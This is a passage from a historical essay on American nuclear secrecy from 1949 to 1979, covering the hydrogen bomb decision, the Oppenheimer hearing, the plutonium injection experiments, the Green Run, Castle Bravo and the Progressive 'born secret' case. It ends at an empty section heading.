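Anyone checking this argument needed to know roughly how many atomic bombs there were, and few people knew. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021) reports that as late as 1951 the secretary of defense refused the Joint Committee's request for the number and location of the country's nuclear weapons, although the committee's members believed the law entitled them to this information.

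### The leak, the gag and seven minutes

The commissioners voted 3–2 against the Super on November 9, but all five told Truman that they favored public discussion. Nine days later the Washington Post ran a front-page story about the weapon, prompted by a senator's remark on a television program that Roebke notes was about secrecy. In response, Truman forbade government employees and advisory scientists to discuss the weapon publicly.

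Truman also appointed Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to a committee to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb, Johnson favored it, and Acheson had the deciding voice. The committee met only twice. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer but was unconvinced, and asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

More details reached the newspapers in January, and a public debate finally began, but Truman's order distorted it. Senators were free to demand the bomb, and several did, as did Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered deuterium, who was not a government adviser. The order silenced insiders on both sides, including Strauss and the generals, so the committee that had thought hardest about reasons *not* to build the bomb could not answer Urey in public. The Joint Chiefs told Truman that it would be "intolerable"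 for the Soviets alone to have the weapon, and he thought their paper made a lot of sense.

On January 31 the three advisers recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He announced that he had directed the commission to "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He did not mention that he had also told Lilienthal to release no further official information without presidential approval. On March 10 he secretly approved preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

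### Would an open debate have stopped it?

Several of the bomb's opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that open discussion might have reversed the decision, and Conant and his colleagues agreed. Galison and Bernstein, though sympathetic to the scientists' moral questions, call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his worries about Congress and the public. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent favored building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it.

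Some people on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate also favored secrecy. Karl Compton, a physicist who advised the Pentagon and supported building the Super, feared that a debate would alert the Soviets to the American project. Hans Bethe, who opposed the Super, feared that a public controversy would push the Soviets into a race. Szilard, who had been fighting official secrecy since 1945, thought the public was not yet ready to judge the question and wanted the United States to make the Soviet Union a generous peace offer first.

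These fears were reasonable, but Moscow already knew more than the people who held them assumed. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, describe a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 that reviewed the wartime work on the Super. Klaus Fuchs attended, and Truman learned that Fuchs was a spy the day after announcing his decision. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have passed on much of use, since the design discussed in 1946 was so poor, but Moscow knew that the Americans had been studying the weapon. By announcing his decision, Truman also told the Soviets that the project was going ahead, which was the main thing Compton had wanted to hide.

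An open debate might have changed the timing more than the outcome. The same January poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow before proceeding. By March, after Bethe, Oppenheimer and others had made their case on television and in print, 68 percent wanted to try for international control first and 23 percent did not, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a similar approach in secret. The scientists' campaign may not have caused the shift in opinion.

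Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any agreement. In *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a symposium on Wellerstein's book (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry consider the earlier chance for atomic control a possible alternative to American secrecy, while Eglė Rindzevičiūtė thinks Soviet consent in the 1940s very unlikely. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could have waited without much danger, because it had a large atomic stockpile and could have caught up quickly. If he was right, a few months of public argument would have done little harm.

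### Three thousand burned magazines

In March 1950 the commission ordered its employees and consultants not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. That month it also learned that Scientific American was printing an article on the subject by Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. The commission had obtained a draft that Bethe had circulated among colleagues.

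The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in Scientific American in 2020, says the commission telegraphed the magazine after part of the issue had been printed. Gerard Piel, the publisher, asked which passages it objected to. The commission replied that naming any details could compromise security. After a closed meeting, it settled for some "ritual deletions". According to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*, these came to four technical paragraphs. The printers melted down the type, and the commission had the 3,000 finished copies burned. Piel recalled that his business partner had suggested burning them because someone might piece shredded copies back together, and that the security officers missed the symbolism of burning them.

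Piel said that the deleted passages included information already in print, as Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported. The best defense of the commission is that outsiders had published many guesses about the bomb, some of them wrong, and because Bethe was an insider, a Soviet reader could learn which were right by seeing which ones he repeated. But a rule based on this reasoning prevents the best-informed people from correcting public errors. Correcting such errors was one of Bethe's aims. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, the version that the Bulletin ran in April, Bethe (1950) said he would try to clear up the many misconceptions in the public discussion.

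The commission did not cut his moral argument, so readers still read his plea to reconsider the bomb. Piel worried more that an official might leak the dispute to Senator Joseph McCarthy or the House Un-American Activities Committee, and that his small magazine might not survive being accused of publishing secrets. So he called the New York Times first. The front-page story protected him, though the FBI watched him more closely afterward.

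### Oppenheimer's case for candor

The United States set off its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, using a design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had devised the year before. Oppenheimer was then chairing a State Department panel on disarmament. *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* quotes the panel's call for "a policy of candor toward the American people", and for at least as much candor toward elected representatives and responsible officials. The panel evidently thought that much of the government was as poorly informed as the public.

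In July 1953, Oppenheimer argued publicly for less secrecy in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He complained that he had to describe the arms race without revealing any of the facts about it. He wanted the government to publish what its weapons could do, roughly how many it had, how that number was likely to change, and its general estimate of Soviet strength, but he did not ask it to publish weapon designs.

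Oppenheimer thought the numbers mattered because both countries were heading toward being able to destroy each other, and being ahead would then mean much less. The New Republic's *The Mind of Robert Oppenheimer* quotes his remark that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviets' two-thousandth. But a voter who had heard only that America was ahead could easily conclude that the country was safe.

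He answered two objections to candor. The first was that it would help the enemy, and he replied that the Soviets probably had most of this information already. The second was that the facts would drive Americans to despair or into a preventive war, but he considered it more dangerous to drift toward a war that nobody had thought through. He also had an embarrassing example of how secrecy could mislead people who should have been well informed. In January 1953 Truman, who had just left office after years of briefings on the evidence, publicly doubted that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

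### The hearing

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that July. In November William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide on the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets. The commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who as Groves's deputy had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, then sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges.

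*Oppenheimer Replies* (1954) shows that the formal question was whether Oppenheimer's continued work as a consultant would endanger the common defense and security. The commission could have settled this by no longer consulting him, since his contract was due to expire on June 30, 1954. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which the government had known about when it cleared him in 1943 and again in 1947. In the one new charge, Nichols accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and of continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision. The commission was now using advice it had requested in secret as evidence against him.

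A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954, under procedures that favored the commission. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, quickly received a clearance and read the FBI's files. The board members spent a week reading them with Robb's help before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance, partly because he first declined to apply when the commission would not clear his colleagues as well. When he did apply, no clearance arrived in time. He could not see the files, and he had to leave the room when testimony turned to classified matters. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss.

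In 1943 Oppenheimer had told Army security officers a story about a Soviet approach to scientists on the project, and they had secretly recorded him. Robb used the transcript, which Garrison had never seen, to question Oppenheimer about details he had largely forgotten. Oppenheimer admitted that he had invented much of the story. This rightly counted against him, since an official with access to secrets shouldn't lie to investigators about espionage. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer again under the rules of 1954.

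The board voted 2–1 against restoring the clearance. All three members considered Oppenheimer loyal, and the majority praised his discretion with secrets but found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "disturbing". On June 29, a day before his contract ran out, the commissioners upheld the result 4–1. Writing for the majority, Strauss cited Oppenheimer's associations and defects of character, and denied relying on his views about the bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth, who had voted with Lilienthal against the Super in 1949, dissented.

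Strauss's disclaimer may have been sincere, but other government scientists would have had trouble believing it. Oppenheimer's advice had appeared among the charges and in the board's findings, and Strauss, who had lost the vote in 1949, now ran the commission. The published transcript also affected how people remembered the earlier debate. Galison and Bernstein think historians have relied on it too heavily, and so have described a fight between two fixed camps when most participants in fact changed their minds.

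Oppenheimer died in 1967 without regaining his clearance. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's records and powers, vacated the 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the commission had used a "flawed process" that broke its own regulations, and that more evidence of bias had since emerged. Much of that evidence had been in government files since 1954, but Garrison could not read it.

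## Radiation experiments and fallout, 1945–1995

The Atomic Energy Commission's closed files also held the results of experiments on hospital patients, some of whom died without learning that doctors had injected them with plutonium. Most Americans first heard of the experiments in late 1993. In January 1994, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate, and it published its findings the next year in the *ACHRE Report*. The committee asked whether the rules on secrecy had been publicly known and reasonable, and whether officials had followed them. It found that officials had hidden some experiments because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

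### Eighteen patients

In August 1944 a vial holding the whole Los Alamos supply of plutonium burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist, and he swallowed some of it. The laboratory's health director pumped his stomach but could not measure how much remained in his body. Oppenheimer approved research into the problem but preferred that any biological studies be done elsewhere. The danger was serious. Radium had killed dozens of people, including workers who licked their brushes while painting watch dials, and factories would soon be handling large amounts of plutonium.

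The researchers planned to give patients a known dose and measure how much they excreted over time. They could then use a worker's urine to work out how much remained in the worker's body. Doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947 (dates from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Others received uranium or polonium, and nobody expected any of the patients to benefit.

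The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments pieced together what the plutonium patients probably knew:

| Hospital | Patients | What doctors apparently told them |
|---|---|---|
| University of Rochester | 11 | Nothing about an experiment |
| University of Chicago | 3 | That the injection was not necessarily for their benefit but might help others |
| University of California | 3 | In some cases that it was a new substance, similar to others used to control growth; in others perhaps nothing |
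| Oak Ridge | 1 | Nothing, according to a doctor who said he gave the injection |

Even the Chicago version was misleading, since it implied that the patient might benefit. When the commission investigated in 1974, it found evidence of consent in only one of the 16 surviving patient charts, that of Elmer Allen, the last person injected. Two doctors had certified that they told him the procedure was experimental, but the committee doubted that they told him it could not help him.

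The doses were too small to make anyone sick right away. The researchers knew that cancer might follow in ten or twenty years, so they mostly chose patients who were likely to die sooner or who had chronic illnesses. But doctors had misdiagnosed some of them, and a few of the Rochester patients were still alive more than twenty years later. In 1973 researchers funded by the commission examined survivors without telling them why. Officials falsely told Allen's doctor and the families of dead patients that the study concerned past medical treatment.

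The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. It accepted that the experiments had been useful, since laboratories still used the resulting test for plutonium workers, with small changes, fifty years later. But it judged all the injections of 1945–47 unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium ones, whose subjects had reportedly volunteered. Even if security required the doctors to hide the name of the substance, they could have told patients that it was an experiment with no medical benefit and asked them to agree. People did write to the commission to volunteer for radiation research.

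### The memorandum of April 1947

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought it revealed nothing that the current secrecy rules protected. The new commission's declassification officer disagreed in February, calling the report "the most dangerous" of those under review because it described injections into people, contained no statement that they had consented, and could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". That July the directors of two divisions at Argonne, a commission laboratory near Chicago, said that releasing the report would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused to release it, on the ground that the injections had not been treatment.

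Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this reasoning into a general rule on April 17, 1947, in a memorandum to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reports that Haywood wanted no document released that mentioned human experiments and might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Officials were to classify such documents as secret. Haywood also ordered three existing documents reclassified, according to the blogger Valtin's (2012) transcript of the memorandum.

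A security reason for secrecy has to involve someone who could use the information to attack or weaken the country. Haywood mentioned no such person. He was worried about patients, their families and voters, who would have been making ordinary use of the courts and public debate.

In Aftergood's terms, Haywood's rule was political or bureaucratic secrecy. The best defense of it is that officials may have seen a loss of public support as a danger to the weapons program, and therefore to the country. The committee thought some of them might have believed this. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything about a program that its managers considered important, and it would be most tempting when the public had the best grounds to object. It also does little for Haywood's second reason, because a patient who wins damages costs the government money without helping an enemy.

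In the same month the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote a letter setting out a much better rule for future experiments. Each had to offer some hope of treating the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. But officials also used these conditions to decide which past experiments they could declassify. None of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before the letter met them, so the reports stayed secret, which helped keep the patients from finding out what had happened to them. The rule reached few of the commission's own researchers.

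Insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949. In December 1948 an insurance official read a paper on blood changes in ten Los Alamos workers and warned of "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees" if they came to doubt the safety standards. That paper was not classified, but the laboratory stamped later ones "Official Use Only". Publicly, the commission said that it limited secrecy to what national security required.

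Presidential orders limited classification to national security from 1951, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials rarely classified the existence of human radiation research after about that time. Officials kept it quiet in other ways, such as telling participants in some meetings that the information was unclassified but should not reach the press or public. The main report on the plutonium patients, finished in 1950, became a basis for safety procedures throughout the nuclear industry, but the public could not get it until 1971.

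Some of those involved in the injections had doubts at the time, although defenders have argued that nobody should judge the injections by later standards because doctors of the 1940s often experimented on patients without asking them. Joseph Hamilton, whose group had carried out the California injections, warned the commission's head of medicine in 1950 that proposed new experiments would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch", according to Deseret News' *1950 memo said N-experiments were Nazi-like* (1993). Buchenwald was a Nazi concentration camp where doctors had experimented on prisoners.

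### The Green Run

The government also released radioactive material over towns and farms without telling the people who lived there. The best-known case took place at the Hanford plutonium plant. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. By 1949 Hanford usually let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, which left less than a two-thousandth of the iodine. On December 3, 1949, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, when a quarter of the iodine remained. They also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust.

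The operation became known as the Green Run because the fuel was "green", or fresh. According to the committee, it released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, gives a total of almost 28,000 curies, including other radioactive material.

The plan called for dry weather and for winds that would dilute the gas before it reached the ground. Instead the cloud hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity reached as much as 400 times the limit meant to protect livestock on plants, and up to about 80 times the permitted level in animal thyroids. The expected health effects were still very small. The committee's table of risks gives 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, so the Green Run probably killed nobody. The low harm was partly luck, because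 the planners did not yet know that people, especially children, would take in most of the iodine by drinking milk. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk negligible but reported that his safety staff would resist another such release.

The Green Run also had an intelligence purpose. The Soviets had tested their first bomb three months earlier, and the Air Force wanted to find their plutonium plants and estimate the plants' output from the gases they released. Even in the bad weather, airborne instruments detected Hanford's gases more than 100 miles away. A published account could have shown the Soviets what to conceal, so the committee found it hard to dispute the need for secrecy about the test's purpose. It was less sure that the test had been worth doing. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work do not mention the Green Run, and a 1952 commission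 report on detection methods mentions it only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument.

The committee distinguished three secrets: that people faced a risk, why the government was taking it, and how the technology worked. At many bomb tests, the government warned the public of a hazard while keeping the design secret. The committee said it could not judge whether a similar warning had been possible at Hanford. A warning that morning might have alerted the Soviets to something unusual, but that would not explain why residents did not find out until 1986.

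Between 1944 and 1947, Hanford's ordinary operations released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, about 80 times as much as the Green Run. In 1946 two security agents took Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, around local farms, where he posed as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers that he was testing a device for measuring animals' health, and he held a radiation probe to the animals' thyroids while the owners looked elsewhere. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials withheld figures on contaminated fish, partly for public relations and partly because the figures might have revealed how much plutonium Hanford made. The second reason was a real security concern, but the people eating the fish received no warning.

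The security reason for secrecy is less clear for the Army's tests in the Utah desert. From 1949 to 1952 its Chemical Corps scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum there in 65 tests of weapons designed to contaminate land. Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel and strongly supported the program, worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would come across the site. He and the Chemical Corps both proposed a public announcement, but defense officials refused. A briefing paper for Truman argued that the public might react badly because it did not truly understand radiation hazards. The committee found no document arguing explicitly that knowing the program existed would have helped an enemy.

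Around this time Conant was chairing a secret committee on how much to tell Americans about atomic, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The committee deadlocked in October 1949, the same month he asked about declassifying the hydrogen bomb question. The members who opposed releasing more about atomic weapons pointed out that the public was not demanding the information.

### Official statements after Hiroshima and Castle Bravo

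Officials began to play down radiation within weeks of the first atomic attacks. In August and September 1945, reports from Japan described people who had survived the Hiroshima blast and then sickened and died. Groves suspected propaganda. On August 25 he telephoned a doctor at Oak Ridge, who suggested that the victims had simply suffered burns whose effects took time to show. Groves then took reporters to the site of the first test explosion in New Mexico to convince them that radiation there was low.

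Officials were roughly correct that the ruins held fairly little lasting radioactivity, because both bombs had exploded high in the air. But the patients had mostly received their doses in the first minute, and talking about the ruins distracted from this. Victims suffered from fever, bleeding and infections, often for weeks, yet Groves told the Senate committee in November that doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

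Groves may have believed the doctor at Oak Ridge, but he had been in the room in May when Oppenheimer told the Interim Committee that the bomb's radiation would endanger life for at least two-thirds of a mile. Occupation censors also held back Japanese reports about the bomb's effects, including medical papers. But the secrecy was far from complete. In 1946 the official American bombing survey reported that most medical investigators blamed radiation for at least 15 to 20 percent of the deaths.

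The next major dispute concerned fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from the cloud of a nuclear explosion. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout covered inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. Rongelap was the worst hit, and the Navy did not begin moving its people until two days after the test.

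On March 11 the commission announced that 236 islanders and 28 Americans had been unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity during a routine test. It said that none had burns and all were well. By then many of the Rongelap people had suffered nausea or itching, and over the following weeks many developed skin burns and lost hair.

The fallout had also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which returned to port with 23 sick men. At a press conference on March 31, Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, said the boat must have been well inside the danger area, but it had been outside the area marked on the commission's own charts. He also suggested that chemicals in the coral dust, rather than radioactivity, had caused the men's skin injuries. The boat's radio operator died that September.

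The commission had a reason not to publish the composition of the dust, even though the fishermen's doctors wanted to know it. Fallout contains traces of a bomb's materials and can therefore reveal its design. Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in dust from the boat, from which the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that a casing of ordinary uranium had produced much of the explosion's energy. But protecting the design did not justify saying that people were well, or delaying telling Americans how far fallout could spread. The commission waited until February 1955 to report that Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles, so cities planned their civil defense for nearly a year without that figure.

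Officials also hid how they were studying fallout. As Deseret News reports, researchers who collected animals' milk and human urine downwind of bomb tests described the work as "nutritional studies". Others used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants so they could measure how much radioactive strontium the bones had absorbed. The committee found clear evidence that officials kept this tissue collection secret for public relations reasons. It had much more trouble finding a security reason in the documents of the time, and the surviving participants struggled to think of one in 1995.

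### Mayak and Windscale

Two accidents in the fall of 1957 show that this problem extended beyond the United States. On September 29 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people from contaminated land, often without telling them why. The émigré biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. But CIA documents released the following year showed that the agency had received reports of an accident by 1959. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989.

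Britain was more open about the immediate danger from a fire that broke out on October 10 in a reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for British bombs. The government told the public about the fire and banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles around the plant. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report of the official inquiry, which criticized how the plant was run, and published a shortened version. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons information again, and feared that the report would make Britain look incompetent. The government released the full text in January 1988.

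### How the facts came out

Much of the American history became public because outsiders kept asking for records. In February 1986 activists persuaded the Energy Department to release 19,000 pages about Hanford, in which reporters and local residents found references to a secret release of radiation called the Green Run. Senator John Glenn then asked for an investigation, which by 1993 had found 12 more secret releases. Further searches by the Energy and Defense departments raised the total to several hundred releases that took place between 1944 and the 1960s.

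The human experiments took longer to attract attention, although scientists had published many of them in medical journals. In 1986, a congressional inquiry under Representative Edward Markey described 31 experiments on about 695 people, but it drew little public reaction. In November 1993, Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* published the names and life stories of several plutonium patients, whom the official reports had identified only by codes. Codes are normal in medical research, but Deseret News describes documents showing that scientists had sometimes removed even patients' initials to make it harder for patients to recognize themselves and sue.

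Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary brought the subject to national attention on December 7, 1993, when she announced an "openness initiative" to release large numbers of her department's Cold War records. She disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests and said that the plutonium experiments had appalled her. The president created his committee five weeks later. O'Leary could release so much because her department held many of the secrets, but her predecessors could have done the same in earlier decades.

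Lawsuits produced documents and publicity more readily than compensation. In 1984 a federal judge found the government liable in 10 of 24 test cases brought by people who had lived downwind of the Nevada bomb tests, partly because officials had failed to warn them. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987, holding that federal law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices of this kind. The ruling did not depend on whether the warnings had been adequate.

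After the courts refused to compensate the victims, Congress apologized to them in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. The law offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests, and $100,000 to uranium miners with certain lung diseases. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which would usually have been impossible. The law did not cover people living near Hanford, who had to sue the companies that had run the plant. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium. Haywood had correctly expected legal claims, but secrecy delayed them until nearly all of the patients were dead.

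### What the committee accepted and what it could not find

The committee accepted that the government had needed to keep some secrets, including the purpose of the Green Run, bomb designs, and perhaps the names of some substances. But it complained that, for many of these secrets, officials gave too little thought to when the need for secrecy would end and often failed to keep records that would later let people learn what they had been exposed to.

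The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that radiation had probably done less damage than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. This is plausible for the Green Run, which probably caused no deaths but left many people near Hanford unwilling to believe anything the government told them about their health. Tom Bailie, a farmer there, showed the committee a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. The committee doubted that any federally funded study could now reassure him, however good it was. But the comparison would be wrong for the uranium miners, who the committee itself said faced a significant risk that they had not knowingly accepted.

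Missing records also limited what the committee could learn. It reported that agencies had lost or destroyed many files, usually years before it began work and probably mostly through routine disposal. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had ordered the destruction of most of the files on MKULTRA, the agency's behavior-modification program. The CIA concluded from what remained that the program had probably not included radiation experiments. The committee found no evidence that it had, but could make only a limited check of the agency's files. In the 1970s and again as late as 1989, officials had purged the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence division files, which had probably contained information on secret releases like the Green Run. The Department of Veterans Affairs found signs that officials had kept confidential files in case veterans claimed compensation for radiation injuries,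 but nobody in the government could say exactly what had been in them.

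## The Progressive case and the "born secret" rule

In March 1979 the US government went to court to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had pieced it together himself. The government's lawyers relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which can be read to make nuclear information secret even when a private citizen has worked it out alone. They won an order against the magazine but dropped the case about six months later, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows such a "born secret" rule.

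### Secret from the moment of creation

Senator McMahon's first draft of the 1946 act would have left basic science free and restricted only the technical information related to it. According to Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress gave up on this because one witness warned that the two kinds of knowledge "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and because the spy stories of early 1946 made legislators more cautious. The final act defined Restricted Data broadly, as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels bombs and reactors), or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release.

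With ordinary classification, nothing is secret until an official decides that it should be. Nuclear information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret as soon as somebody produces it and an official can only release it. The definition does not mention who produced or owns the data, so it can cover a private person's ideas. The act does not forbid anyone to work out a nuclear secret, but it does forbid them to pass it on to unauthorized people. Quist points out that someone without a clearance could even have an original idea and then not be allowed to possess it.

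This mattered little in 1946, when the government controlled almost all nuclear work, but it mattered more after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 encouraged companies to build reactors. The new act made declassification easier by letting the commission publish anything that posed no "undue risk", whereas the old act had barred publishing anything that would harm the country's defense at all. But the new act also added the *design* of weapons to the definition of Restricted Data.

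For decades the government relied on voluntary compliance. Scientific American cut Bethe's article in 1950 at the government's request, and in the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium when the commission asked them to. Because they complied, no court had to rule on whether the government could have forced them.

### An article from interviews and encyclopedias

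Morland had little training in physics. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, the bomb's co-inventor. He and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the secrecy gave Americans a false sense of safety, not to help anyone build a bomb. Morland thought the information should be public "so that ordinary citizens may have informed opinions about nuclear weapons".

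On February 27, 1979, the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and they offered to help rewrite those parts so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused and said it would go ahead unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8. The next day, Judge Robert Warren barred publication while he considered the case.

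### What the government had to show

The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, but in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government also had to show that the magazine had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

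Both sides submitted statements from eminent scientists. Bethe, now supporting the government, said the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described, and he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programs knew it. One of the magazine's experts, however, used an article by Bethe as a source. Bethe had long treated the hydrogen bomb as a special case. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes him as saying that, unlike the atomic bomb, it involved "a real secret to protect".

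In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from Morland's article, and that a country would still need large factories and talented scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error nobody noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one.

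Warren saw three differences between this case and the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers covered events from three to twenty years earlier. The government had not shown convincingly that publishing them would do more than embarrass it. And no specific law had forbidden their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbade publication in this case. Warren also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

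The judge based his decision on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Warren's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He had good evidence that hydrogen bombs are terrible, but much less that this article would lead to one. In his opinion he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, but in his formal findings he wrote that publication *will* cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Another country would have needed years to turn the article into a weapon, so it is hard to see how the damage could have been immediate.

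Warren was plainly uncomfortable with the order, which he believed to be the first of its kind in American history. Before issuing it, he offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The editors refused. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reports that their lawyer said they considered their First Amendment rights non-negotiable. Warren issued the injunction on March 26.

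### How the lawsuit confirmed the secret

The government's lawsuit confirmed that Morland's drawings were right, which a foreign scientist had no way to know before. Day had asked the department to verify them, but a classification officer could hardly do so openly. In his published findings, Warren called the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. He added that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. The article stayed out of print, but anyone who read the ruling now knew that an amateur had worked out the design from interviews and library books.

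The government could not easily have avoided this. To win, it had to prove that the article was accurate and important, which was what it wanted to hide. Keeping quiet can also give a secret away. Quist reports that in 1940 and 1941 a Russian expert noticed that American journals were publishing very little about the atomic nucleus and correctly concluded that the Americans were keeping the subject secret.

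In September 1979 another Wisconsin publication, the Press Connection, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained essentially the same information as Morland's article. The government then abandoned the suit, since an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. The magazine had already appealed, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's October 1 ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of a single word, "dismissed". *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

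Warren's opinion is therefore the only court ruling that directly addresses born secrets. Parker (2009) says in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides a precedent for later decisions about classification, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

The government has since been more careful with this power. Under a 1998 regulation, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. This at least makes a named official responsible. The first such declaration, in 2001, covered a laser method for enriching uranium. Secrecy News, which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable", knew of no later one as of 2021.

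### Was the government right to try?

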